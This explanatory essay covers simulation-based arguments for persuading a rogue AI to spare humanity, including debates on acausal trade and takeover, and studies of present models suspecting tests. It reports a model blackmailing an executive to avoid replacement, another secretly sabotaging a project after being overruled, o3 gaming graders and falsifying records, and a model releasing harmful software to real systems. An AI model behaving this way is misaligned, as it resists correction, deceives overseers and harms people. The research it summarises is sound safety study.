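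A credence of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is enough only if passing the test is worth as much to the AI as its whole income. The smaller the reward, the surer it must be:

| Reward for sparing Earth | Credence at which the AI breaks even |
|---|---|
| As much as its whole income | about 1 in 2.2 billion |
| One millionth of its income | about 1 in 2,200 |
| Ten times the value of Earth's sunlight | about 1 in 11 |

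An AI that mainly wants to survive may be close to the top row, because simulators can switch it off. Matolcsi hoped to get more from such an AI by having the simulators guarantee its survival if it handed power to a new AI that shared human goals, give it a 50% chance if it only spared people, and give it at most a 25% chance if it did neither. He later agreed that this part would probably fail, because others could run simulations that rewarded the same AI for doing something else.

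The AI may also lose more from delay than from the sunlight it gives up. It might want to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, and sparing people would slow it down. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year. Allowing for aliens who might be expanding towards us, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of everything it could ever reach. He thinks that people who care about their families would readily set aside one part in ten million to compensate such AIs. The reward would again be ten times the loss, so the AI would again need to be about 9% sure.

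These figures assume that the AI has already won. During a takeover, people might still defeat it or build a rival AI, so the AI could lose much more by leaving them alive. Matolcsi concedes that his offer would not stop an AI from using weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chances of taking over. The AI would lose only a few planets by using them, which is trivial compared with a better chance at the whole universe.

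### Whether the survivors can pay

How sure the AI should be depends on how many civilisations like ours succeed. Suppose that a fraction s of them do, and that each of these runs N simulations in which a rogue AI takes over. If the AI judges its position by counting instances, the odds that it is simulated are sN to 1 − s. It should spare Earth if

s × N × G > (1 − s) × L.

In Matolcsi's example, half of all civilisations succeed and each runs two simulations, so the AI should be two-thirds sure it is in one. If only one civilisation in a thousand succeeds, each successful civilisation must give simulated AIs more than 999 planets in total to make up for the one planet an unsimulated AI gives up. It could run 100 simulations and give the AI in each ten planets, or run one and give its AI a thousand.

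Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued to Matolcsi in the comments on the post that the number of simulations doesn't matter. He is right if the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, because then only the total reward matters. Under the other rule for counting copies, extra simulations would not raise the AI's credence that it is simulated, so a surviving civilisation would do best to put the whole reward into one simulation. Matolcsi prefers a million simulations that each offer ten planets to one that offers ten million. Both take about the same resources, and he thinks the first AI to take over may reason less carefully and be more impressed by a high chance of being simulated than by a small chance of an enormous reward.

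The same formula shows what share of its resources each surviving civilisation would have to give up for a year's delay. One part in ten million is enough if more than about one civilisation in eleven succeeds. If one in a thousand succeeds, the share rises to about one part in 100,000, and if one in 100 million does, it rises to nearly everything.

Soares thought success might be even rarer. He and Matolcsi discussed this in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events at the smallest scale split the world into branches. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance of success without thinking that 20% of the branches from here succeed, because they may be unsure about something that is the same in nearly all of them, such as how hard it is to build a safe AI. Soares supposed that humanity is 75 quantum coin flips away from success. The branches where humanity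 survives would then have about one part in 40 billion trillion of the total weight, and could barely secure a single star for the other branches by giving up everything they owned.

Matolcsi replied that the chance of success is surely not so low, and that the survivors could have branched off 200 years ago rather than today, or be any civilisation similar enough to have had the same fears. He added that Soares's own career made little sense on this view. A quantum accident at conception could have replaced Soares with somebody else, so if such accidents hardly affect the outcome, neither could his work, and he would do more good by buying mosquito nets. Soares answered that 75 coin flips might well be enough if they began decades ago, because they could change who was born. He had offered 75 as the number at which survivors would have too little to trade for a star, not as an estimate of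 our chances.

There are more survivors if we look further back, but Soares objected that they would also have far more lost civilisations to rescue and less reason to choose ours. Matolcsi answered that only the ratio of survivors to lost civilisations matters. Each survivor can choose a rogue AI at random to reward, while other survivors choose others. Suppose there are 2^100 kinds of rogue AI, all equally common. Each kind makes up the same tiny fraction of the unsimulated AIs and of the AIs that survivors reward, so the odds facing any one AI are the same as if there were only one kind. Soares also worried that survivors could not guess whether a distant AI wanted paperclips or gold obelisks, but they can find out what an AI wants by simulating it.

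Another participant compared the scheme to insurance. In the example, three civilisations each have an independent 50% chance of losing control of their AI, and each would give up a thousandth of its future resources to avoid extinction. If they all agree to use some of their resources to rescue one another, everyone survives unless all three lose control, which has a probability of one in eight.

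Soares replied that their failures would not be independent, and that better-prepared civilisations would refuse to insure one like ours, just as nobody would start an insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who has a visible tumour. The other participant answered that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than one in a thousand comparable civilisations should survive. By the formula above, that is enough to secure a year's delay.

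The survivors must also be willing to give up the resources. Soares guessed that they would rather have one large flourishing universe than two small ones. Matolcsi thought that a small minority could provide enough, and said he meant to contribute. Others doubted that he could bind his future self, just as a child can't bind the adult he becomes to spend his money on comic books. Another warned that acausal trade might have dangers nobody yet understands, and that it would be wiser to promise only to think about the scheme. Matolcsi settled on a weaker promise to support the scheme unless a serious new objection appeared. An AI that thinks such promises have an even chance of being kept should halve the expected reward, which still leaves five planets against one.

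### Whether the payment can reach this AI

Soares also raised a more technical objection, that distant simulators don't know which civilisations really existed and were lost. They can only imagine plausible ones, nearly all of which never existed. He compared this to a box of gas that began compressed in one corner and has since spread out. Anyone can describe a plausible arrangement of the particles today, but hardly any of those arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backwards. If simulators need 50 more bits than physics does to single out a real rogue AI, only about one in a million billion of their rewards will go to a match for one. An AI with a good understanding of which worlds are real could use this to become almost certain that it was not simulated.

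Matolcsi answered that the young AI has the same difficulty. It notices that gravity has a certain strength and that its makers have two eyes, but it doesn't know whether such details are typical of unsimulated worlds or only of simulated ones. The details are equally surprising whether or not it is simulated, so an AI that began two-thirds sure that it was simulated should stay two-thirds sure. To tell the two cases apart, it would have to know more about which worlds are real than a mature superintelligence with the resources of galaxies does.

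Matolcsi also argued that the simulated AI need not match the unsimulated one. In his example, one AI wants paperclips and the other wants corkscrews, and each knows that exactly one of them is in a simulation. Each should give up one planet for a chance at ten, however different they are, as long as neither can tell whether it is the simulated one.

Another commenter objected that for an AI using Solomonoff's prior, a simulation takes longer to describe, because the description must locate the simulators and then the simulation. Matolcsi thought the lengths were about equal, since one description picks out Earth and the other picks out a planet with a server on it. Soares sided with the commenter, and he and Matolcsi agreed to bet $100 on the question and appoint judges.

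They never needed the judges, because Soares conceded the point while they were drafting the terms. He accepted that simulators could look for real alien species in their own territory, hide from them and wait for one to build a rogue AI. The AIs they tested would then be real, and the simulators would not have to guess which worlds existed. Another participant still thought an ideal reasoner would usually be able to tell whether it was being tested. Soares agreed that deceiving a superintelligence about this would be hard, but he no longer thought the argument depended on it.

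He thought the aliens in this scenario had no need to hide. They could approach any rogue AI they met and offer it a star for the people who built it, or for stored copies of their minds. A rogue AI that expected such buyers would have a reason to keep copies. Soares thought this "sale to local aliens" more likely than any simulation scheme, but expected the results to be strange rather than pleasant, because aliens might want human minds for their own purposes. An AI could kill everyone and sell the copies later. Matolcsi would give at most two planets for that, and only if the copies were conscious, because he wants people to stay physically alive. He would still run other simulations to influence an AI that finds no aliens nearby.

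### Whether simulators would want people spared

Yudkowsky and Soares give a broader answer on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most of *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* is about tests that humans might build, but they discuss more powerful simulators in a footnote. They allow that a superintelligence might worry a little about such simulators, but say it would have no particular reason to think that they cared how it treated us. An alien simulator might just as well be angry if the AI *didn't* kill people. The AI would have to weigh these remote possibilities against the resources that humans control on Earth, which would be immediately useful as it started to expand.

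A commenter on *Alignment by default* had made a similar objection the year before. Simulators might be testing how well the AI designs solar collectors, or looking for the best way to get rid of humanity. If rewards for sparing people and rewards for killing them are equally likely, they cancel out. The post's author replied that hardly anyone would run a simulation to reward killing for its own sake. Deaths would usually be a side effect of some other test, and the AI could avoid them while giving up very little. The commenter answered that human survival is a very specific outcome, which most tests would not encourage.

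The AI can have reason to spare people without ruling out hostile simulators, as long as simulators who reward sparing people are sufficiently more probable. Suppose a reward is worth a millionth of the AI's income, so that it breaks even at a credence of about 1 in 2,200. If it assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to simulators who reward sparing people and 1 in 2,000 to simulators who give the same reward for killing them, the difference is 1 in 2,000, which is just enough that it should spare them. If the second probability were 1 in 1,500, the difference would be 1 in 3,000, and it should not spare them.

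Matolcsi gives a reason to expect a difference in people's favour. The descendants of a civilisation like ours would have a special interest in this period of history, and some of them would remember fearing that an AI would kill their families. People already say publicly that they would reward an AI for sparing them, and he wrote his post partly so that a future AI would read it. So the footnote's claim that an AI has no particular reason to expect kind simulators is too strong for simulators descended from people like us. It is more convincing for unknown aliens and for rogue AIs, which could run simulations of their own.

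### What remains in dispute

Soares came to accept much of the arithmetic. He had first misread the offer as a request for far more than one planet. When another participant corrected him, he agreed that asking for so little makes the deal worthwhile for the AI. He still objected to calling it a way to "bamboozle" anyone. Matolcsi agrees that the deal isn't a trick, since luckier people give something up to help unluckier ones.

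Matolcsi and Soares still disagree about how many civilisations survive, how many of those would give up resources to help strangers, and whether others would offer the AI more for Earth. Matolcsi expects few higher offers, because an AI that values all planets equally would never give ten planets for one. Soares expects many other offers, few of them from anyone friendly to humanity. If Soares is right that surviving civilisations are extremely rare or have better uses for their resources, the offer fails even if the AI reasons as Matolcsi hopes.

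Matolcsi's argument requires an AI that takes simulations seriously, wants something that simulators are willing to give, and commits itself before it investigates. But the AI might want things that no decent civilisation would grant, such as power over the people it spared. One commenter argued that an AI persuaded by this kind of argument would also be fooled by anyone else who promised it vast rewards, and would never manage to take over the world. Another replied that this AI is not being cheated, because on average it gains resources.

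Matolcsi takes seriously the possibility that an AI will refuse to give up a planet it can see for ten it can't. He guesses that an AI with this attitude would usually be too limited to take over the world, but notes that some people are shrewd about politics and would still never act on an argument about simulations. He thinks the scheme gives a strong reason to doubt anyone who is more than 80% sure that a rogue AI would kill literally everyone. He thinks people should still use ordinary means to try to prevent a takeover, because billions might die even if the AI accepted the offer, and the survivors would keep only one planet out of everything humanity might have reached.

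## How the risk changes with many would-be simulators and a long future

Matolcsi and Soares disagreed about how many outsiders might compete for a rogue AI's cooperation. A long future could contain a great many, since anyone who ever has enough computing power could run copies of an AI that people build this century. If all the simulators wanted the same thing, a larger number of them would have more influence over the AI. If half wanted the opposite of what the others wanted, the AI might decide that their wishes cancel out and go back to serving the people around it.

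### What a simulation costs

In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (web version 2001, journal version 2003), Bostrom estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. He multiplies this by 100 billion people living 50 years each to get 10^32 to 10^35 operations for the whole mental history of humankind. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could run that history in at most about a ten-millionth of a second.

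Bostrom's multiplication is off by about a factor of a hundred, partly because he counts three million seconds in a year instead of nearly 32 million. His inputs give roughly 10^34 to 10^37 operations per history. The planet-sized computer could still run between about 60,000 and 60 million histories every second, and his argument allows for errors of several orders of magnitude.

These figures cover only brains. Bostrom expects the surroundings to add little, because a simulator can leave out the inside of the Earth, represent distant stars crudely and fill in microscopic detail when somebody is about to look for it. If a person notices a flaw, the simulator can edit that person's memory or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. Computers are the main exception, because people can check their results, so the simulator may have to represent every logic element.

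Simulating one AI system would take far less computation than simulating a whole species. If the AI needs 10^17 operations per second, the top of Bostrom's range for a brain, a year of its operation takes about 3 × 10^24 operations. The planet-sized computer could then run some 300 million billion such years every second, if simulating the AI's surroundings added little computation.

### Why early systems make good targets

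Simulating an AI takes more computing power as its world fills up with computers. Bostrom suggests that simulating our machines might eventually take more computing power than simulating our brains. The first powerful AI systems are therefore easier to simulate than their successors, and their decisions may determine which successors exist.

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, gives another reason for outsiders to be interested in this period. The "cosmic host" is his name for whichever beings' preferences dominate at the largest scale, and it might include simulators, distant superintelligences or gods. If these beings can't reach us physically, they have little influence here today, because people don't know what the host wants, mostly don't care, and can do very little beyond Earth's crust. A superintelligence could work out the host's wishes and would have the power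 to act on them, so outsiders would have good reason to care what kind we build.

A longer future provides more computing power for copying the same set of early AI systems, each of which has only one original however many copies are run. Some civilisations might even wait billions of years for the universe to cool before running their copies, because computing takes less energy at low temperatures.

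### A thousand simulators instead of one

None of these authors calculates what happens to an AI's beliefs as simulators multiply, so the following model is new and deliberately simple. Suppose that M simulators each run n copies of an AI, and that the AI divides its belief evenly among the copies and the original. Its credence that it is simulated is

Mn / (Mn + 1).

Its credence that it belongs to one particular simulator is n / (Mn + 1), which is close to 1/M when there are many copies. If each simulator runs 1,000 copies, the results are:

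| | 1 simulator | 1,000 simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in total | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of being unsimulated | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of belonging to a given simulator | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The extra 999 simulators reduce the AI's credence that it is unsimulated by a factor of about a thousand. They also reduce its credence that it is in any particular simulator's simulation by about the same factor, so that possibility is still 1,000 times as likely as being unsimulated, as it was when there was only one simulator. The simulators' total influence on the AI's behaviour increases only if they push it in the same direction.

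Suppose that 510 of the 1,000 simulators want the water system to open its sluice and the other 490 want it shut. All of them offer the same reward, and for now the stakes in the unsimulated world are no bigger than one copy's reward. The 490 cancel out 490 of the 510, which leaves 20 simulators with 20,000 copies between them, or 2% of the total, against one original. The simulators' net influence is 20,000 times that of the unsimulated world, so the system opens the sluice. The unsimulated world would decide the outcome only if the split were within 0.00005 percentage points of even.

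Disagreement among simulators still helps when much more is at stake outside the simulations. If the flood is a million times as bad as one copy's reward is good, a million copies that would all be rewarded for opening the sluice roughly balance the one original. If 51% would be rewarded for opening it and 49% for keeping it shut, most of the rewards cancel, leaving a net 20,000 copies in favour of opening, and the original outweighs them by 50 to 1.

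The AI's ignorance may protect it better than an even split among simulators would, but very little evidence can remove that protection. An AI with no idea which side is larger gives each a 50% chance, so the expected rewards cancel whatever the true numbers are. But with a million copies and equal stakes, evidence that moves its estimate of the share who want the sluice open from 50% to 50.0001% is enough to change its decision. A capable reasoner who thinks about simulators for long will probably find such evidence.

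Cancellation also requires simulators to want opposite things. If one wants the sluice open and another wants a bridge painted blue, the AI can do both.

### When rough cancellation is enough

The balance has to be nearly perfect because the AI is nearly certain that it is simulated. Suppose instead that the AI doesn't know whether anyone will run copies, and doesn't treat the number of possible copies as evidence that they exist. If each of 1,000 potential simulators has an independent 0.1% chance of running copies, there is a 37% chance that none does. A 2% imbalance within the remaining 63% gives a net pull of about 1.3%. If the stakes are equal, the unsimulated world then matters about 29 times as much to the decision.

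A longer future can remove this protection. With 10,000 potential simulators, the AI's credence that it is unsimulated falls to about one in 6,300, and the 2% imbalance is more than a hundred times as strong. This requires the simulators' decisions to be independent. If one fact would stop them all, such as accurate copies being impossible to make, adding potential simulators changes little. For an agent that uses the universal prior, extra simulators must eventually share a limited amount of weight, whatever they decide.

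More may also be at stake for the original in a longer future. A future ten times as large may contain ten times as many simulators, but the original's decision may also affect ten times as much. For an AI that has fixed goals and values resources in proportion to their amount, the two changes offset each other, unless the simulators also raise their rewards. A pure predictor such as Matolcsi's Oracle doesn't weigh stakes, so a bigger future gives it no reason to favour the unsimulated world.

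### Guessing what the simulators want

Wei Dai expects a predictor to face pushes in many directions from different simulators. In the comment quoted by *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he says the predictor would be "highly motivated to reason about the distribution" of these pushes instead of assuming they cancel out. The model supports his view, since even a small imbalance among the pushes can determine the result.

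Simulators' goals could lean strongly in one direction if many simulators are AIs that escaped their makers' control. Bostrom raises the possibility that nearly all alignment failures, across all civilisations, produce AIs with goals in the same direction. Nobody understands the mechanisms well enough to rule this out. But goals that sound identical may still conflict. A thousand superintelligences might each want high reward for itself, and none would gain anything from a new AI that also wanted high reward for itself.

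Tom Davidson expects simulators with different purposes to share an interest in acausal trade. In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* (2026), he argues that a trader would simulate our period because it comes shortly before civilisation can lock in deals. Even a simulation run for entertainment or to study history would show who gains power after advanced AI arrives, what they value and whether they are willing to trade. Davidson expects the people running it to sell this information to neighbours who want to make acausal trades. An AI that believed this might try to look like a reliable trading partner, whatever else each simulator wanted.

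Commenters doubted several steps in the argument. One said that nobody has a decision theory sound enough to show that acausal trade happens. Another pointed out that people produce useful information by accident far more often than they sell it. A third suggested that simulations run for entertainment would favour entertaining outcomes, which would make them less informative to traders. Simulations might also run very late in the universe's history, when there is little left to trade or everyone has already committed to deals. This possibility weakens the link between a long future and greater danger, because the latest simulators may have the least reason to influence anyone.

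The commenter who doubted acausal trade also worried that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all. Traders would have to rely on samples, which would let some civilisations benefit from trade without giving anything in return. Davidson replied that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each should itself be simulated about a million times. A civilisation could then reward only those it had seen rewarding others. He wasn't sure that civilisations could reach this arrangement.

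### Norms instead of bargains

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch doubts that simulation is the best way for distant civilisations to deal with one another. If each simulates the other, the simulations nest without end. He thinks reasoning about each other would take less computation, and he cites a result in logic called Payor's lemma.

Two agents can cooperate without simulating each other if both follow this rule: cooperate if you can prove that a proof of our cooperation would be enough to make us cooperate. If they had a proof that they will cooperate, they could easily prove that such a proof is enough, because they would already know that they cooperate. Their rule would then make them cooperate, so a proof of their cooperation is enough to make them cooperate. The agents can follow this reasoning too, which satisfies the condition in their rule, so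 they cooperate. The argument takes about six lines of logic.

Critch expects civilisations that reason about each other to settle on shared norms, because following a norm pleases many partners at once. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as skins, fences and firewalls, which one should cross only with consent. An AI that wanted to follow this norm would have a reason to leave the sluice shut. But Critch strongly suspects that these norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

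A reviewer of the post agreed that abstract reasoning would usually replace simulation, but was less sure about the norms, which might depend on facts that nobody here knows. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals and have a norm against them. Some agents might feel too secure to need norms, or might not consider humans advanced enough to deserve protection. The reviewer also doubted that Payor's lemma is the right model, because searching for proofs is intractable.

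Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, tries to work out what some of the norms would be. A Schelling point is an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. For example, two people who must meet in Paris without communicating might both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch asks what intelligent beings everywhere would say about a moral question if each was trying to give the most common answer. He expects them to say that stealing is bad rather than good, because every civilisation needs stable expectations about who controls what, and this argument is short enough for very different minds to find.

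He argues that an exact tie on such a question would be very strange. A majority of 50.1% settles the answer, and not knowing which side leads is no evidence that the sides are equal. The same is probably true of simulators' wishes, but an AI that can't guess which side leads still has no reason to favour either.

An AI couldn't infer what simulators will reward even from a settled answer. Critch distinguishes recognising a norm from following it, and in one of his examples only about 1% of civilisations follow the norm even slightly. A simulator could know that stealing is bad and still reward an AI for stealing. One reader suggested that the easiest answer to converge on is that everyone should follow their own sense of morality. Under that answer, simulators would have no common demand.

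Uncertainty about who is simulated could give simulators a reason to behave well. In a 2001 paper, Bostrom notes that even people in the unsimulated world can't be sure that nobody is simulating them. Everyone would have to consider that simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds, so everyone might have a selfish reason to act ethically. This would restrain simulators only if they expected anyone simulating them to care about ethics.

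### Could the simulators agree?

The two groups in the model, of 510 and 490 simulators, have a reason to negotiate. If the 490 raised their copies from 1,000 to 1,041 each, their copies would outnumber the other group's, and the 510 could then add more of their own. Elga's "brain race" would continue until both groups had used far more resources than they wanted to. They could avoid this by agreeing on one demand, but their net pull would then rise from 2% to almost 100%, which would be worse for us unless the demand was harmless. If they agreed to stop running copies, the pull would disappear.

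Agreement would be hard to reach. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) lists five assumptions behind Bostrom's proposal that we respect the host's norms. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some useful sense, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the universe at large. Some of those preferences must give us a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be only about 17%. Messages between distant stars take so long that civilisations could hardly bargain, and some might prefer to hide or not care what happens elsewhere.

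Simulators that can't communicate might still cooperate by reasoning about one another. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* extends the evidential link between Dr. Evil's choice and Dup's to the many agents who may reason alike in a large enough universe. DiGiovanni (2025) is sceptical, and in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* he sketches a model in which agents' decisions correlate much more strongly with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. If he is right, the 510 simulators might coordinate with one another but not with the 490, which would leave the 2% imbalance in place.

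Even allies may find it hard to cooperate. Each simulator pays for its own copies, while all 510 benefit if the AI opens the sluice, so each would prefer the others to pay. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* discusses a similar difficulty, in which people underfund things they all value on moral grounds. It recommends research into voluntary agreements but calls the free-rider problem "surprisingly hard to escape".

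### Does running simulations invite termination?

People might hope to reduce the danger by not running simulations themselves. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene argues that we should abstain for our own safety.

Like Jenkins, Greene thinks that simulators may shut down any simulation whose inhabitants start running their own. All the computing ultimately takes place on the original simulators' machines, so unchecked nesting could increase the demand for computing power without limit. Simulators could instead change the inhabitants' physics or psychology to stop them from building machines that can run simulations, but this might ruin a simulation meant to study history.

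Greene illustrates the risk with Margaret, a computer scientist whose program can run millions of simulations of her past life. To prevent simulations within simulations, the program terminates any simulated Margaret who decides to use it. Using the program is worth 1 to her if she is unsimulated and −1 if she is simulated, and not using it is worth 0.

If Margaret runs the program, her choice is strong evidence that the original Margaret ran it too, in which case she is almost certainly one of the millions of copies. Under evidential decision theory, running it is therefore worth nearly −1, so she should abstain. Causal decision theory gives no stable answer. The more confident she is that she will run the program, the more she should expect that doing so will end her life, which is a reason to abstain. But as she grows more confident that she will abstain, she should think it more likely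 that she is unsimulated and could run it safely.

Termination would harm a whole civilisation far more than running simulations would benefit it. If the harm were 1,000 times as large as the benefit, running simulations would be worthwhile only if the risk of termination were below about 0.1%. Greene compares this with the Large Hadron Collider. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that it would cause a giant implosion, only extreme benefits would have justified continuing the work. He applies similar reasoning to experiments to detect whether we live in a simulation.

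Greene argues that simulators' reason to stop nested simulations doesn't extend to every technology that uses computing power, because most technologies need a limited and predictable amount, while unchecked nesting doesn't. He is less able to rule out simulators who allow many levels of nesting, or who move everyone to a paradise afterwards, but he thinks we know too little about simulators' morals to rely on either possibility.

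His argument is about simulators who study history or run simulations for entertainment. Simulators who want to influence an early AI need to run each copy only until it makes its decision. Most copies may therefore stop long before anyone inside could build a simulation, and if we chose not to build one, those copies would not last any longer.

### Would abstaining help?

Our decision not to run simulations is some evidence about what other civilisations decide, though it can't directly stop a distant one from running them. If we refuse for reasons that apply equally to our potential simulators, they have probably refused too, and we are probably unsimulated. Greene presents this as a previously unnoticed reason to believe that our world is unsimulated.

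This evidence would have to be extremely strong to reassure the AI in the model. If our decision showed that half of the 1,000 simulators would also abstain, the AI's credence that it is unsimulated would rise only from one in a million to one in 500,000. For that credence to reach 50%, the number of copies would have to fall from a million to one. Bostrom's 2001 paper explains why such near-universal abstention is unlikely. Advanced civilisations would all have to lose interest in simulations, or consider them immoral and enforce a ban against every rich individual who disagreed. Rogue AIs that want to influence other AIs have no obvious reason to share Greene's concerns.

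A promise to abstain would also be hard to keep over a long future, since people today can't bind their descendants. It might do harm if only well-meaning civilisations kept it. Suppose the 510 simulators in the majority would reward an AI for sparing people, and the other 490 would reward it for killing them. If just 21 of the 510 abstained on principle, the 490 would outnumber the remaining 489.

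## What present AI systems do when they suspect a test or simulation

Christiano predicted that good evidence of simulation failures would appear long before the failures became catastrophic, because they "should afflict even relatively weak reasoners". At the time, no practical system reasoned at all like his imitator A. Today's language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often write out long chains of reasoning before they act, in which they sometimes consider whether their situation is real.

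When present AI systems suspect that their situation is artificial, they usually suspect a test. This suspicion is a modest kind of simulation hypothesis, and it is often correct, because developers put many copies of each new model through artificial situations. The simulators are the model's own developers, who can retrain the model or withhold it from release if they dislike its behaviour. Researchers call a model's judgment that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*, whether or not the judgment is correct.

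The probability that a model is being tested depends on the situation. Ordinary users start far more conversations than testers do, so a model asked for a soup recipe should assume the request is real. But a model reading a company's email might discover, on the same afternoon, that an executive is having an affair and that he is about to shut the model down. Nearly every instance that has read such emails was in a test, so by Elga's principle the model should strongly suspect that it is in one too.

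### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the results of testing 16 models from several developers in that situation. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmailing the executive looked like the model's only way to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 86 of 100 runs, and in 96 of 100 when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction.

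The researchers then added a notice to Opus 4's instructions that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment and should consider which before going on. Across 500 runs, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the 107 runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of the 324 where it stated that it was in an evaluation. It gave no verdict in the other 69.

The gap between 55.1% and 6.5% doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour. The model itself judged whether the scenario was real, and it may have said "real" more often in runs that were already likely to end in blackmail. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its actions.

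The effect of the notice is better evidence of a cause, because the researchers decided when to include it. Even if Opus 4 had blackmailed the executive in all 69 undecided runs, its overall rate with the notice would have been just under 30%, compared with at least 86% without it. Raising the possibility of a test apparently prevented most of the blackmail, although the notice may also have made the model more careful in other ways.

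Matolcsi's proposal relies on an AI behaving better when it suspects it is in a simulation. In this experiment, though, the model suspected that its developers were running the simulation, and their wishes are easy to guess. The result also suggests that developers' tests may underestimate how often a model would misbehave outside them.

Models that suspect a test do not always behave better. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, had models work on a fictional research project that would remove an AI's ability to report on its own internal states. According to the project's records, the model had objected and its manager had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It said it suspected an evaluation in 12 runs and interfered in 7 of those, compared with 4 of the other 8. The two rates would have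 been equal if it had interfered in one fewer of the 12 runs.

With so few runs, the comparison could easily miss a real effect. The model may also have recognised the test in all 20 runs but mentioned it in only 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion more often than any other model in the experiment and carried out all but one of the secret interventions. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that it did both because it recognised the scenario as a test. A model might behave well because it thinks its developers are watching, or take more risks because it thinks nobody real can get hurt.

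### How suspicion grows during training

In March 2026, Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI and Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which traces where such suspicions come from. They examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This training was meant to improve o3's abilities and came before any safety training.

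The researchers gave these versions alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Over the training period, the share of samples in which the model voiced awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

One experiment suggests that such thoughts arise when they could be useful. The researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. In another version, scoring *below* the threshold would block its release. Reasoning about the evaluation became more common over training only in the first version. o3's reasoning about tests therefore seems to depend on what it could gain from that reasoning, unlike the water system's belief that it was simulated, which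 came from counting copies.

Describing this as a belief about being simulated may be misleading. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that the model's reasoning was not particularly concerned with whether it was being tested for alignment or whether the scenario was real. The researchers who noticed the increase had first assumed that the model was trying to work out one or the other. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that it often reasoned about what a grader or monitor would look for, and sometimes used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably. They use the term *metagaming* for all reasoning about scoring and oversight that are not part of the scenario itself.

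A model may also suspect a test without writing the suspicion down. In a test of whether it would falsify records, versions of o3 from late in training showed metagaming in 54.9% of samples and misbehaved in 95.2%. By release, after safety training, these figures had fallen to 2.7% and 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to keep its thoughts about graders out of its written reasoning. The researchers are still looking for a way to tell which. In the test where a high score would block the model's release, metagaming rose over the same stage from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%.

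Forkast, a news site, reported in 2026 that Apollo Research had found stated awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% in a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected tests less often or may have stated its suspicions less often.

Models seldom voice mistaken suspicions of being tested when they are working with real users. OpenAI confirmed metagaming, which includes these suspicions and other thoughts about oversight, in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in a sample of public traffic and in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of its staff's use of its coding agent. The suspicions alone are presumably rarer. This is far from the strong regime that Christiano feared, in which a system is almost certain that it is simulated, though the samples can't show suspicions that a model doesn't voice.

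### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

Christiano's imitator does harm by treating the real world as a simulation. Some AI systems made a similar mistake in 2026, although nobody had given them an argument about simulators.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of outside organisations during security exercises against fictional targets. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The three cases came from a review of 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic later found a fourth.

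In its first account, in July, Anthropic said the models had mostly acted on a false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It considered the cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, it published a longer assessment and withdrew its stronger claims about the models' beliefs, because it had relied too much on the models' own statements about what they believed.

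The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which released harmful software that ran on 15 systems outside the exercise. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. The investigators showed separate instances of the same model the responses it had received from the systems it contacted, one at a time and without context. These instances judged that 79% of the responses probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of the real internet.

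Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. Just before the model committed to releasing the software, it noted that its target might be real in about 88% of replays with these signs, compared with about 11% without them. Yet it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays whether or not the stronger signs were present. When Anthropic stated unambiguously that the model was dealing with the public internet, it always abandoned its original route for releasing the software, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to release it.

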